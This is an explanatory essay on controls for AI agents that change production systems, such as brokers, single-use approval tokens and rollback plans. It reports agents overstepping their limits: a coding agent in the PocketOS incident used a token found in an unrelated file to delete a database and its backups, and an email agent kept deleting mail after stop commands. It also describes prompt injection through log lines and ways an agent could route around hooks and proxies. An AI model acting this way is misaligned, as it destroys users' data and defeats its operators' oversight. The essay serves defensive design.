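# Approval tokens, leases and rollback requirements for AI agents that change production infrastructure

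## What a production write is and why an agent's writes need conditions

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and issues commands to complete a task. Companies that run websites, databases and other online services have begun to use agents to help keep those services running. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) lists the agents' tasks as sorting alerts, reading logs, applying repairs and writing scripts to diagnose faults. Approval tokens, leases and rollback requirements are conditions that engineers place on work that changes a system while people depend on it.

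### Live systems and how people change them

Production is the live environment of machines, databases and settings that serves real users. Engineers first try a change in staging, a copy of production that is usually smaller. The copy never matches production completely, and some bugs appear only under live traffic, however good the testing. Hilton (2017), a member of Google's reliability engineering team, explained that the team therefore assumes any new release may contain such a bug.

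Much of production runs on machines that companies rent from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). To create, change or delete rented resources, an engineer, or a program acting for one, sends a request to the provider's API, its interface for software. Each request carries a credential (a key or token) that proves which user or role is calling. When the request arrives, AWS evaluates the policies for that identity to determine whether to allow it.

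Teams that manage many resources seldom type these requests by hand. They describe the system they want in text files, and a tool such as Terraform works out which API calls will make the cloud match the files. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. The files have an edit history, so a colleague can review a change before it happens and the team can go back to an older version. *Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that extends this practice to the agents it runs, with each agent's prompt, tools, secrets and resource limits set in Terraform definitions.

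The ordinary change process developed around such files. An engineer proposes an edit, a colleague reviews it, a tool applies it, people watch the error rates, and somebody reverts the edit if the rates climb. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* adds that non-emergency rollouts should go out in stages, to small fractions of traffic and capacity at a time. This caution is warranted because roughly 70% of outages at Google came from changes to a live system, according to *My notes on the SRE book*, a summary by a reader, Ilmo, of the company's book on reliability engineering. The figure is second-hand and covers one company, but the book dates from 2016, so people and ordinary scripts made those changes, and production writes were already dangerous before agents could issue them.

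### Reading, proposing and writing

A production write is any operation that changes the state of a live system. A read fetches information without changing the system. A proposal describes a change, for example through an edit to the infrastructure files or a dry run, and somebody else can accept or reject it.

Several recent designs for agents build on this separation. Podala Narasimha sorts an agent's tools into "observe", "propose" and "act", and lets the agent observe and propose freely even in production, since a person still has to merge the proposal. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) likewise calls for tool interfaces that separate observation, change proposal and execution. Not every design requires approval for all writes, though. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for scientific computing, the agent may edit files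 inside the user's own workflow and data directories without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or to submit any workflow.

Restarts are the writes that people most often approve without scrutiny, because the configuration looks the same afterwards. But AWS assigns the access level "Write" to RebootInstances, the action that restarts rented machines. According to AWS's *RebootInstances*, the call only queues a reboot request, and AWS performs a hard reboot if a machine doesn't shut down cleanly within a few minutes.

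"Restart" covers even more on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs in small units called pods across a pool of machines called nodes. Argo Rollouts' *Restarting Rollout Pods* describes one common kind of restart as an ordinary rolling upgrade triggered by a changed timestamp. Another method is to delete the pods and let Kubernetes replace them. That may interrupt the service, and CNCF's *a guide to restarting pods in kubernetes using kubectl* (2025) warns that a standalone pod, one that no controller manages, never comes back. An agent with permission to "restart things" could therefore be running a routine upgrade or permanently deleting a pod.

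A permission change alters what every later request can do, even though it stops no program and moves no data. AWS gives these changes a separate access level, "Permissions management", and its *Access levels in policy summaries* advises customers to restrict or monitor policies that include it. AWS lists detaching a policy from a role as both permissions management and a write. A permission change can also affect systems far from the one where it was made. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries web traffic for other sites, traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in one database system's permissions. The change made the database put multiple entries into a file that the company's bot detection used. The file doubled in size and then spread through the network.

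An operation's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a read or a write. AWS classifies ExportImage as a write, for example, although the name suggests a read. Reads such as GetPasswordData can also do harm by disclosing sensitive data. Confidentiality needs its own controls, and the conditions that follow apply to writes.

### One node out of three

Suppose a service runs one copy of its program on each of three nodes and needs two of those nodes to carry its traffic. An operator wants to install a new kernel on node-1 and asks an agent to drain it, which means moving its work elsewhere and taking it out of service. The Kubernetes drain command closes the node to new work and evicts the pods already there. Once the command finishes, the operator can power the machine down, according to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*. Another command later reopens the node.

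With all three nodes healthy, this request is safe because it leaves two nodes running and the service needs only two. But its safety depends entirely on facts outside the request, and those facts can change. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for a control layer between agents and production systems, gives an example with the same kind of service. Two agents each hold approval to drain a different node. Each approval was reasonable when it was given, with three nodes healthy, but if both drains go ahead, the service is left with one. Huang, a student essayist whose cases come up below, makes the general point that a series of individually approved operations can add up to an outcome nobody approved, as these two drains would.

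He and Yu describe other ways an approved drain can go wrong. An agent with approval to drain a test node may present that approval for a production database node instead. Two tasks may use the same permission at once. The response may also get lost on the network, leaving the agent unable to tell whether the operation took effect, so it sends the operation again. We can add a simpler case, in which node-2 fails by itself between the approval and the drain, and the agent takes the service down by following its instructions.

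### Why the conditions must sit outside the model

The central argument for placing conditions on an agent's writes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's plan can be wrong, and text that the agent reads can steer it.
2. Instructions in a prompt do not bind the system that executes the agent's requests.
3. Agents act at machine speed, which leaves people little time to intervene.
4. Therefore something other than the model must enforce the conditions on a write.

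The claim about faulty plans requires only that nobody can rule out a bad plan for a given write. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight months in which Microsoft used more than 20 agents in managing its data-centre networks. The agents regularly tried to call tools outside their declared scope because the model had hallucinated capabilities, and the access controls blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts that the team detected. That count is not a rate and excludes undetected attempts, so it does not measure how often an agent errs. The deployment does show that agents in real operations overstep even when nobody is attacking them.

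An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read as it works. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log line containing an instruction for any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. In the drain example, a forged log entry naming node-3 as the faulty machine might be enough to steer the agent.

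Evidence that agents go wrong no more often than reviewed scripts, on live tasks and with hostile text among their inputs, would refute this premise. Malik and colleagues argue that scripts were trusted with access to production because the same inputs give the same outputs and engineers can read and test the code beforehand. An agent may act differently when given the same inputs again. People also make mistakes and fall for forged messages, which is a large part of why the ordinary process includes a reviewer. That is a reason to put conditions on human writes, but not to exempt agents from them.

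When a request reaches AWS, the provider evaluates it against policies, which don't include the agent's prompt. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, points out that in the Replit deletion of July 2025 the code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credentials still worked. Instructions can also be lost. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes a Meta researcher who told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but the agent's memory system dropped the instruction.

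A live system that itself reads the operator's instruction and refuses conflicting requests would be a counterexample, but it would still meet the conclusion's requirement, because it moves the condition out of the prompt and into the machinery that executes requests. A sceptic could better reply that a good enough model will obey its prompt even if nothing enforces it. That reply disputes the premise about faulty plans, and the same evidence would settle both.

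Speed is the weakest of the three premises. When the Meta researcher's agent began deleting her mail in bulk, she sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand. Huang uses the case to argue that oversight failed. It is a single anecdote about an inbox, and the agent failed to obey a stop instruction addressed to the model, so the case supports the premise about prompts at least as well as the one about speed. He and Yu offer stronger support when they remark that cancelling an operation cannot call back a request that the remote system has already accepted.

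Some writes are slow. A drain gives programs time to shut down and keeps retrying the evictions that Kubernetes refuses, so an attentive engineer might well interrupt a bad one halfway. Timings from real operations would refute the premise about speed if they showed that people usually notice and stop a harmful write before it does damage. My guess is that they would show this for some drains and staged rollouts but not for deletions. The argument for conditions could still hold without that premise. If plans can be wrong and prompts cannot enforce limits on the agent, a human watcher is the only remaining safeguard against a bad plan, and the speed of the write only determines how much the watcher can help.

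"Outside the model" means that a component the agent cannot alter examines the request and can refuse it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has finished a software feature but cannot put it into production until the test pipeline, the code-review system and the security scanner have each supplied a signed statement. Microsoft goes further for core platform services and network devices by giving agents no write access. The agents pass repairs to playbooks, which are fixed workflows that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Malik and colleagues report zero unauthorized writes over the eight months, but this is the company's own count and would not include authorized writes that caused harm.

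The node-drain example shows the same thing on a small scale. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes a three-node cluster whose owner requires at least two of three pods to stay available. The first drain succeeds, but a second one issued too soon blocks until a replacement pod is ready, no matter who or what issued it. Without such a rule, a drain can evict every copy at once, according to the practitioner's guide *Kubernetes node drain and cordon*. Even with the rule in place, deleting the pods directly bypasses it, so an outside condition protects only against writes that have to pass through it.

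It also doesn't supply good judgment. The prototype built by He and Yu authorized an undesirable effect under a policy they had deliberately made permissive. Podala Narasimha, who reports no measurements for his design, concedes that a restart the policy allows may still be wrong.

### Five preconditions

Five preconditions answer the failures described so far. Each should hold before an agent writes to production.

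| Precondition | What it requires | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped approval | An approver authorizes one exact write on one named target. | The agent uses an approval for node-1 to drain node-3. |
| Lease | Authority lapses at a stated time unless someone renews it. | The agent acts on a permission left over from last week's maintenance. |
| Preflight check | Software tests the write against policy and live state just before it runs. | Node-2 has failed since the approval, and the drain would leave one node. |
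| Restart limit | A fixed cap applies to restarts and retries. | The agent keeps restarting a service whose real fault lies in a database. |
| Rollback plan | The team has a tested way back before the write begins. | The drain harms the service and nobody knows how to restore it. |

The restart loop scenario comes from Podala Narasimha, who considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. An agent that holds its own long-lived key to production can bypass all five preconditions by sending the request directly.

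## Keeping production credentials out of the agent's hands

Suppose the agent in the node-drain example has approval to drain node-1, and a file on its machine contains a cluster administrator's key. The agent can use the key to call Kubernetes directly and drain node-3. Kubernetes accepts the request because the key is valid, and it doesn't check the approval. The key works even after the lease has expired. The request never reaches the software that runs the preflight check and updates the restart counter, so the check doesn't run and the request isn't counted. The rollback plan covers only node-1, so there is no plan for restoring node-3.

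### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every request to change a protected resource is checked, and that there is no other way to reach the resource. The idea comes from operating systems, where a component called a reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies it to cloud providers' APIs.

Hooks and proxies, like prompt rules, may leave the agent another route to production. A hook is a small program that the agent's software runs before each tool call, and it can block the call. If a hook blocks the drain command by name, the agent can write a script that sends the same request to the Kubernetes API, and the hook checks only the command that starts the script. A proxy inspects requests on the network between the agent and the API. If the API also accepts requests that bypass the proxy,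 the agent can send them to the API's ordinary address.

Hooks and proxies still catch ordinary mistakes with little effort. An engineer can test whether a company has complete mediation by sending a harmless write from the agent's machine straight to the target with each credential the machine can reach. The target should refuse every attempt.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage.

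The agent needed a token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, and the deletion took nine seconds. It erased the production database and its backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

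Published accounts disagree about when the PocketOS deletion happened and how much data the company lost. Crane calls 23 April "the day before our incident" and places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, which makes it 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives the same date. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which implies a Saturday deletion, but Saturday was when the founder posted, a day after the deletion.

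The claim of permanent loss comes from that post, which the founder wrote before the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, both reasonable readings of the post. But the founder told Leib that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed the timing, counting from when the two men connected on Sunday. The founder also wrote that Railway had recovered the data in a follow-up post, dated 27 April and reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

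The founder had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so his agreement that data was recovered is better evidence than Railway's word alone. But only Railway says that all the data came back. The 30 hours run from the deletion to the founder's post, by which point his customers were working again from the old backup. The customers waited until Sunday, roughly two days, for the missing three months of data.

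Crane blamed both vendors. He quoted Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" able to stop tool calls that could destroy production environments. He also argued that a system prompt cannot be the only safety layer. Cursor appears to have offered no public defence. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Leib reported asking both for comment but printed no reply.

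The agent wrote a "confession" saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That text is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards writes a plausible explanation and may have no record of why it acted. The command and the token's permissions are firmer evidence, and Railway agrees about both. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the authenticated request the same way it would have treated one from a deployment script.

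Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that this token had account scope, the broadest, because the token-creation flow did not make the choice obvious. Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but none of them restricts which operations a token can perform. If the domains belonged to the same production environment as the database, as seems likely, even a token limited to that environment might have allowed the deletion.

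Railway's main fix still lets an agent delete volumes through the API, but makes those deletions less destructive. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions would get the 48-hour grace period that dashboard deletions already had. Separate delays now protect the backups too. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked what would change, and another user replied that anyone who doesn't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine. That advice depends on every developer knowing about every copy of every key. PocketOS misjudged what its token could do even though it knew it had the token.

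### How a broker replaces the agent's credentials

The token in the PocketOS file was a standing credential: it worked at any time and for any task. A minted credential comes into existence only after a particular write has passed its checks, covers as little as the platform allows, and soon expires. The Sovereign Execution Broker, which He and Yu published in June 2026, is a prototype built on this difference. Their example is an agent that wants to open port 443 on a firewall to one range of internal addresses. The write then goes through these steps:

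1. The agent reads the live system and submits a proposal. Its own credentials allow reading and proposing, and nothing else.
2. A separate admission service tests the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate for it. The certificate is an approval token, whose fields the next section explains.
3. The agent's software sends the broker the certificate and the exact request. The broker verifies the signature and compares the operation, target and parameters with those in the certificate.
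4. The broker confirms that the certificate has not expired, that the company has not since withdrawn it or changed the policy behind it, and that the target has not drifted too far.
5. The broker tests whether anything on the write path can enforce each limit in the certificate, a condition that He and Yu call "scopeable".
6. The broker reserves the certificate's nonce in a database, so that a second copy of the request will fail.
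7. The broker asks AWS or Kubernetes for a short-lived credential, performs the write, and signs a record of the outcome.

All the checks must pass. If one fails, the broker signs a record of the refusal and mints nothing.

On AWS, the broker gets its credential by calling AssumeRole, which issues temporary keys for a role. The broker attaches a session policy that further restricts the keys, and tags that tie them to the certificate. These keys are valid for at least 900 seconds, but the firewall change takes about a tenth of a second, so the credential remains valid for nearly 15 minutes after the change is finished. In the prototype, the broker's proxy holds the credential, and the agent never receives it.

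For Kubernetes, He and Yu report tokens that last 60 seconds. Standard Kubernetes does not issue service-account tokens for less than ten minutes, so a team copying the design should confirm the lifetime its own cluster grants.

### Making the target refuse everyone else

A broker adds no protection if the cloud provider still accepts the old keys, so He and Yu require production APIs to reject writes from agents, developers' workstations and ordinary service roles.

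Teams on AWS use service control policies, which set limits for all the accounts in a company's organization, to deny high-risk writes unless the caller is the broker's role or a session that the broker issued, identified by its tags. A permission boundary, which caps a role's permissions, limits the agent's role to reading and proposing changes. Only the broker may assume the roles that can change production.

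On Kubernetes, only the broker's account, not the agent's, has the right to create, update, patch or delete protected resources. Kubernetes also sends changes to an admission webhook, an outside service that can reject them before the cluster accepts them. The webhook looks for a certificate identifier and nonce on the request and compares them with the broker's database.

If PocketOS had run under rules like these, the API would have refused to let the holder of the token in the unrelated file delete a volume. Such rules require a provider that can tell callers apart and restrict operations to one of them.

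Rules that block direct writes to production are hard to install in a company that already has many ways of changing it. Deployment pipelines write to the cloud, as do the Kubernetes controllers that replace failed pods, and a blanket refusal would stop both. The company has to decide which resources to protect and which accounts keep their write access, and an agent might find a way to use any exception. This operational complexity is one of the limitations that He and Yu list for the design.

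### When cloud permissions cannot express the change

Cloud permissions are coarser than approvals. In the firewall example, an AWS session policy can limit the minted credential to adding inbound rules on one named firewall. But AWS permissions may be unable to restrict those rules to port 443. If so, the credential's holder could also open the remote login port to the whole internet, which nobody approved.

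The scopeable test addresses this problem by checking whether the platform's own permissions can enforce each limit in the certificate or, failing that, whether a proxy or admission check that the broker controls can. If any limit can't be enforced, the broker refuses the request before it mints a credential. For the port, the broker's proxy checks the requested port and address range against the certificate before forwarding the request to AWS.

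The port limit therefore holds only while the request goes through the proxy. If someone stole the minted credential during its 900-second lifetime, the organization-wide policy would accept it, because the broker had issued the session with the right tags. He and Yu reply that session policies, tags, the proxy path and conditions on the target role limit the damage. The session policy and tags cannot block a request for a different port on the same firewall, because AWS policies cannot specify a port. A condition that accepts requests only from the proxy's network endpoint could block it, and He and Yu include one of that kind in their list of available AWS restrictions. Any team that relies on the proxy to restrict parameters should require that network condition.

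### What the prototype's tests measured

He and Yu wrote the broker in about 4,200 lines of Go and ran three copies on an Amazon Kubernetes cluster. They timed two kinds of write: a change to a Kubernetes workload and a firewall update on AWS. After 100 warm-up runs, they made 5,000 timed requests for each configuration, one at a time, with live calls to AWS, Kubernetes and the database.

The table gives median times in milliseconds.

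| Configuration | Kubernetes, added | Kubernetes, total | AWS, added | AWS, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call with ordinary permissions | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 85.0 |
| Logging only | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 86.1 |
| Certificates without a broker | 0 | 12.6 | 0 | 85.4 |
| Proxy with fixed policies | 8.5 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 93.2 |
| Full broker | 28.2 | 40.7 | 136.9 | 221.9 |
| Broker without the drift check | 16.1 | 28.6 | 51.6 | 136.6 |

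The broker's totals are estimates that He and Yu made by adding its overhead to the time of a direct call. The totals exclude admission time. Most of the overhead comes from two calls to the provider. On AWS, the broker spends 85.3 ms reading the live state and 46.7 ms obtaining the credential. Checking the signature and comparing the request with the certificate take less than a third of a millisecond.

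The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overhead on AWS. Its conclusion gives an overhead of 195 ms instead of 136.9 ms, and its text gives 105.2 ms for minting instead of 46.7 ms. The discrepancies are nearly equal (58.1 and 58.5 ms), so a single superseded measurement of minting probably explains both. Either overhead is negligible for a firewall change that already waits for a person's approval.

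Throughput could matter more to a large company. The Kubernetes path peaked at 820 requests per second and the AWS path at 240, after which AWS began rejecting requests for credentials. Even 240 per second is far more production writes than a few agents should be making.

He and Yu tested the broker's security in nine scenarios with 1,000 cases each, including requests without a certificate, requests that did not match their certificate, reused nonces, malformed certificates, and parameters outside the approved range. The broker rejected every case. The researchers injected these faults deliberately and simulated the network partitions and database crashes in a test harness to avoid disrupting their live cloud systems. In the partition test, the broker lost contact with the service that announces revocations and began refusing all requests once its stored copy of the revocation data expired,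 after five seconds.

They also simulated 50 crashes of the broker. The 25 crashes before the call to the target caused no writes. After the other 25, during or just after the call, the broker correctly determined and recorded every outcome without repeating a write. That recovery used targets that can recognize a repeated request, which not every API can do.

The results are good evidence that the checks work on requests that reach the broker. Running a thousand cases adds less evidence than it might seem to, since a signature check should reject a missing signature every time. None of the nine scenarios tests an agent that calls the cloud API directly with a key it found somewhere, although bypass is first in the paper's list of threats. The accompanying proof that an agent cannot change production without a valid certificate doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that agents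 hold no standing credentials and that the target refuses outsiders, and neither was true in the PocketOS deletion.

He and Yu report these attack results only for their own broker. Without a measured comparison, their claim that it protects better than logging or fixed policies rests on the design argument, which is sound if the configuration is correct.

### Inherited tokens and subagents

An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs with the developer's access. It can read the same files and environment variables and use command-line tools that are already logged in. Removing tokens from the laptop helps, but the agent can still use any copy that was missed. Having the target system refuse the agent's requests is a stronger defence because it works even if a token remains.

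A rule that denies direct writes does not protect against some inherited tokens. A token that can edit the organization's policies could be used to remove the rule, and a token that can act as the broker could be used to make changes with the rule still in place. Both kinds must therefore be kept off any machine where an agent runs.

In Railway's response, Abdelwahab recommends the company's MCP server, which lets AI tools manage Railway projects through a fixed set of operations. The user signs in through a browser, chooses the projects, and leaves no token on disk. This is safer than keeping a token in a file, as PocketOS did. The PocketOS agent, however, didn't use tools like these. It sent a plain web request with a token it had found. An agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it could reach another token, so Abdelwahab is wrong to claim that, with predefined tools, "it's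 not possible for an agent to go rogue".

An agent may start subagents to handle parts of its task, and these commonly run in the same environment with the same files. Each subagent is another place where a credential can end up. A parent agent that holds no production credential can't pass one on, which is a strong practical reason for using a broker.

An agent can still pass on a certificate. The prototype's request names its caller, but He and Yu's matching rule compares only the certificate's identifier, nonce, operation, target and parameters. As written, any subagent that obtains an unused certificate could present it. The damage is small, because the certificate permits one write that somebody has already approved. It would be harder to tell afterwards which agent acted, because the broker's signed records, as specified, don't include the caller. A deployment with many subagents should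 add a caller field.

### Break-glass access and a failed broker

When production needs a repair sooner than the normal path can deliver it, people can use break-glass access, which is emergency access that is logged separately and kept outside the agent's write path. In He and Yu's design, an authorized operator signs an override, which is governed by a separate emergency policy. The broker verifies the signature, makes the change if that policy allows it, raises an alert and writes a permanent record.

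This override works when, for example, the revocation service is unreachable, but not when the broker itself is down, because the broker has to execute it. A company therefore also needs an identity that the target will accept directly, which is a standing credential of the most powerful kind. He and Yu assume that agents never share it. For that to hold, operators would have to keep it away from the laptops where they run agents, and they should be wary of an agent that asks them to use it on its behalf.

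A compromised broker is worse than any single leaked token because it can assume every role that changes production, and no downstream system would reject its requests. He and Yu assume that the broker, its signing keys and its database are trustworthy, and they propose running the broker in an isolated environment. The argument for concentrating power this way is that a company can guard and review one small program more thoroughly than keys scattered across dozens of machines. That argument weakens if the broker grows to cover many clouds, each with its own proxy and exceptions. Even an uncompromised broker will execute a harmful change if the admission service has wrongly certified it.

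If the broker is down, no agent can write to production. It is a single point of failure, according to He and Yu, who recommend running copies in several data centres, with a standby database. Their prototype ran on Kubernetes, one of the platforms it controls, so a company that copied this setup could lose the broker in the same cluster failure it wanted an agent to repair. The fallback has to be a person with break-glass access, because a spare production key would let the agent bypass the broker.

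## Approval tokens that authorize one exact action

When a broker requires a certificate for every write, how strictly it limits the agent depends on what each certificate allows. The certificate is an approval token, a signed, single-use record that authorizes one exact action on one target with fixed parameters. For the node drain, the token lets the agent drain node-1 once. The agent cannot use it to drain node-3, drain node-1 again, or delete node-1.

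### What does not count as an approval token

A login token proves who is calling. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates this proof of identity (authentication) from the decision to allow a particular request (authorization). An agent with a valid login token may still lack authority for its request. The token used to delete the PocketOS volume was a login token of this kind.

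A change ticket records a team's agreement to do some work, usually in prose such as "drain node-1 for the kernel upgrade on Tuesday". An approver can rely on the ticket when deciding whether to issue an approval token. But Kubernetes cannot compare the ticket with a request, so an agent could quote the ticket number while draining node-3.

Many agent programs also let the user approve a command and all later commands like it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* accepts these "persistent trust grants" for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, parameter shape or resource and the company can revoke it. It advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of a type. For example, a person who gives a wildcard grant when asked to approve draining node-1 also approves draining node-2 and node-3. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents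 in Production at Scientific User Facilities* is stricter and says that a remembered approval must not authorize a later action.

An "approved" field supplied by the agent doesn't prove that anyone approved the action, because the agent, or whoever planted text for it to read, can write that field. He and Yu tested their system with a tool response that contained a false claim of approval and a forged administrator override, and the system issued no token.

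A more elaborate design can have the same weakness. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a prototype from Ond Holdings in which a gate checks a signed token and writes a receipt. The service that performs the write then accepts the receipt from the caller without requiring the gate's signature or checking the gate's database. Wang acknowledges that anyone with the service's access credential could forge a receipt, and limits the prototype to trusted callers. For an untrusted agent, the component that performs the write has to verify a signature the agent couldn't have produced, or look up the approval itself.

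### The fields and the errors they prevent

| Field | In the drain example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The maintenance agent, acting for a named operator | A subagent that copies the token can use it. |
| Approver | The engineer or policy service that agreed | The requester approves its own request. |
| Action | Drain | The agent deletes node-1 under an approval to drain it. |
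| Target | node-1, with an identifier for this particular machine | The agent drains node-3, or a new machine that has taken over the name. |
| Parameters | The expected resource version and any options | The agent adds an option that deletes pods outright instead of evicting them. |
| Audience | The broker for the production cluster | Another cluster's broker accepts the token and drains its own node-1. |
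| Expiry | 18:00 today | The agent uses the token next month, when nobody expects a drain. |
| Policy version | Version 12 | The token still works after the company has forbidden daytime drains. |
| Nonce | A random value | Anyone with a copy uses the token a second time. |

The error in the approver row has occurred in GitHub, a widely used product that hosts code and runs deployment jobs. A company can require a reviewer to approve a job before it runs. Until October 2023, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a person on the reviewer list could start a deployment and then approve it. GitHub then added an option that lets administrators block self-approval, but a company that leaves the option off still permits it.

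In ZeroGate and in KedgeFlow, He and Yu's more recent design, the service that issues a token also signs it, so the signature does not identify the person who approved the action. A KedgeFlow token points to an admission certificate containing a hash of the supporting evidence, which may include a human review. An auditor can trace the approval to a person only if the company has kept that evidence. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for letting agents use secrets that they never see, ties the approval to a person more directly because users sign it with their own credentials.

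KedgeFlow addresses the problem with subagents that the Sovereign Execution Broker left open. Its broker checks the token against the user, the calling process and a cryptographic key that the caller must hold, so it refuses a subagent that copies the token but lacks the key. ZeroGate's token also has fields for its holder and session, but the gate takes their values from a trusted adapter, the component that prepares the request, and those values do not prove who is presenting the token.

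### From a proposed drain to a claimed token

KedgeFlow (He and Yu) uses a node drain as its test action, so its rules can show how the example proceeds from proposal to execution. It calls the token a grant and the broker a gateway.

The agent proposes the drain, and software outside the model records the proposal so that nobody can edit it afterwards. KedgeFlow's drain takes exactly two arguments, the node and the resource version that the agent expects the node to have.

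**Put it in canonical form.** Two programs can write the same request differently:

```
{"node": "node-1", "expected_version": "8841"}
{"expected_version":"8841","node":"node-1"}
```

The difference in order and spacing doesn't matter to a person, but it changes the bytes and therefore the hash. KedgeFlow uses a restricted version of RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes one order and one spacing, as in the second line. It also rejects any request that contains the same field twice. Otherwise one program might read the first value and another the last, and the approver could see node-1 while the broker drained node-3.

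**Hashing** turns text of any length into a short value, here 256 bits written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same value.

**Sign it.** The issuer puts the request's hash and the other fields into the token and signs the whole. In He and Yu's notation, the signature covers

P ‖ 0 ‖ C(E⁻)

where E⁻ is the token without its signature field, C(E⁻) is its canonical form, 0 is a single zero byte, P is a fixed prefix that names the protocol, and ‖ means joining end to end. Without the prefix, a signature that the issuer had made for some other purpose might pass as an approval.

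The agent sends the token to the broker with the request. It can safely carry the token because any edit would invalidate the signature. The agent can instead send only the token's 64-character hash, and the broker then fetches the token from a fixed, trusted address.

The broker verifies the signature, expiry time, audience and caller, and then compares the action, target and parameters with those in the token. Wang also requires the software to work from the request it will actually send, because an agent could repeat the approved hash while sending a different request. Under Wang's second requirement, no component may alter the request between the comparison and the call.

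The broker claims the token by marking it as used in a shared database. It obtains a credential for the target only after this, then rechecks that the policy still applies and sends the drain.

Suppose a forged log entry leads the agent to change node-1 to node-3. The canonical text differs by one character, but its hash is unrelated to the old one. If the agent leaves the token alone, the broker detects that the token and the request specify different nodes. If the agent edits the token to match, the signature fails, and the agent can't make a new one because it doesn't have the issuer's private key. It would have to ask for another approval. *SUDP* works in the same way. The signature covers a value computed from the session and the hash of the operation. The component that holds the secret recomputes this value before acting, and any change to the operation changes the result.

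Matching protects only what the request contains. The standard Kubernetes drain command has an option that deletes pods instead of evicting them, which skips the rule on how many must stay available. A token for "drain node-1" that didn't cover options would let the agent add this one. He and Yu avoid the problem by having the broker translate the two arguments into a fixed call with no room for extras. They warn that a tool for running shell commands may offer no such restriction. A token for "run upgrade.sh on node-1" has to include a hash of the script, or the agent can rewrite the script under the same name. In Wang's test, which wrote files to Microsoft's Azure storage, the token contained the hash and length of the data.

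The approver also has to read the frozen fields. An agent can describe a request as "routine maintenance on node-1" when its target field contains node-3, and a valid signature would then authorize draining the wrong node. The software that shows the request to the approver should therefore build the display from the canonical form and include the agent's description only as commentary, if at all.

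Authorizing only one exact action adds delay, since even a harmless correction needs a new token. Wang tested whether issuing tokens in advance helps, using 4,800 writes to Azure. Advance approval cut the 95th-percentile wait between a worker taking up a write and getting permission to send it from 25–334 milliseconds, depending on the load, to 10–11. But the whole process, from preparation to verified write, took longer on average at every load. At the lightest load it took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.05, largely because prepared tokens sat waiting for their turn. Approving early makes sense for a drain scheduled for tonight, which has to wait anyway, but not for one the operator wants now.

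### A single-use allowance

A nonce prevents reuse only if every broker checks it against the same record. Suppose two tasks present the node-1 token to two brokers at the same moment. Each broker looks up the nonce, finds it unused, marks it "used", and sends the drain, so the drain goes out twice even though both brokers followed the rule.

The lookup and the write therefore have to form one atomic step, meaning the database completes both or neither, with no other step in between. Even if each database does this correctly, a token can still be reused across separate databases. Wang gives the example of two regions that keep their own nonce records and each accept a copy of the same token. ZeroGate keeps its record in one database file on one machine, and Wang claims no protection beyond that.

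The order of events within the step also matters. ZeroGate originally read the clock before waiting for its turn to write to the database, so a token could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang found the fault with a test that held up the database until a token had expired. The corrected version reads the clock after the wait.

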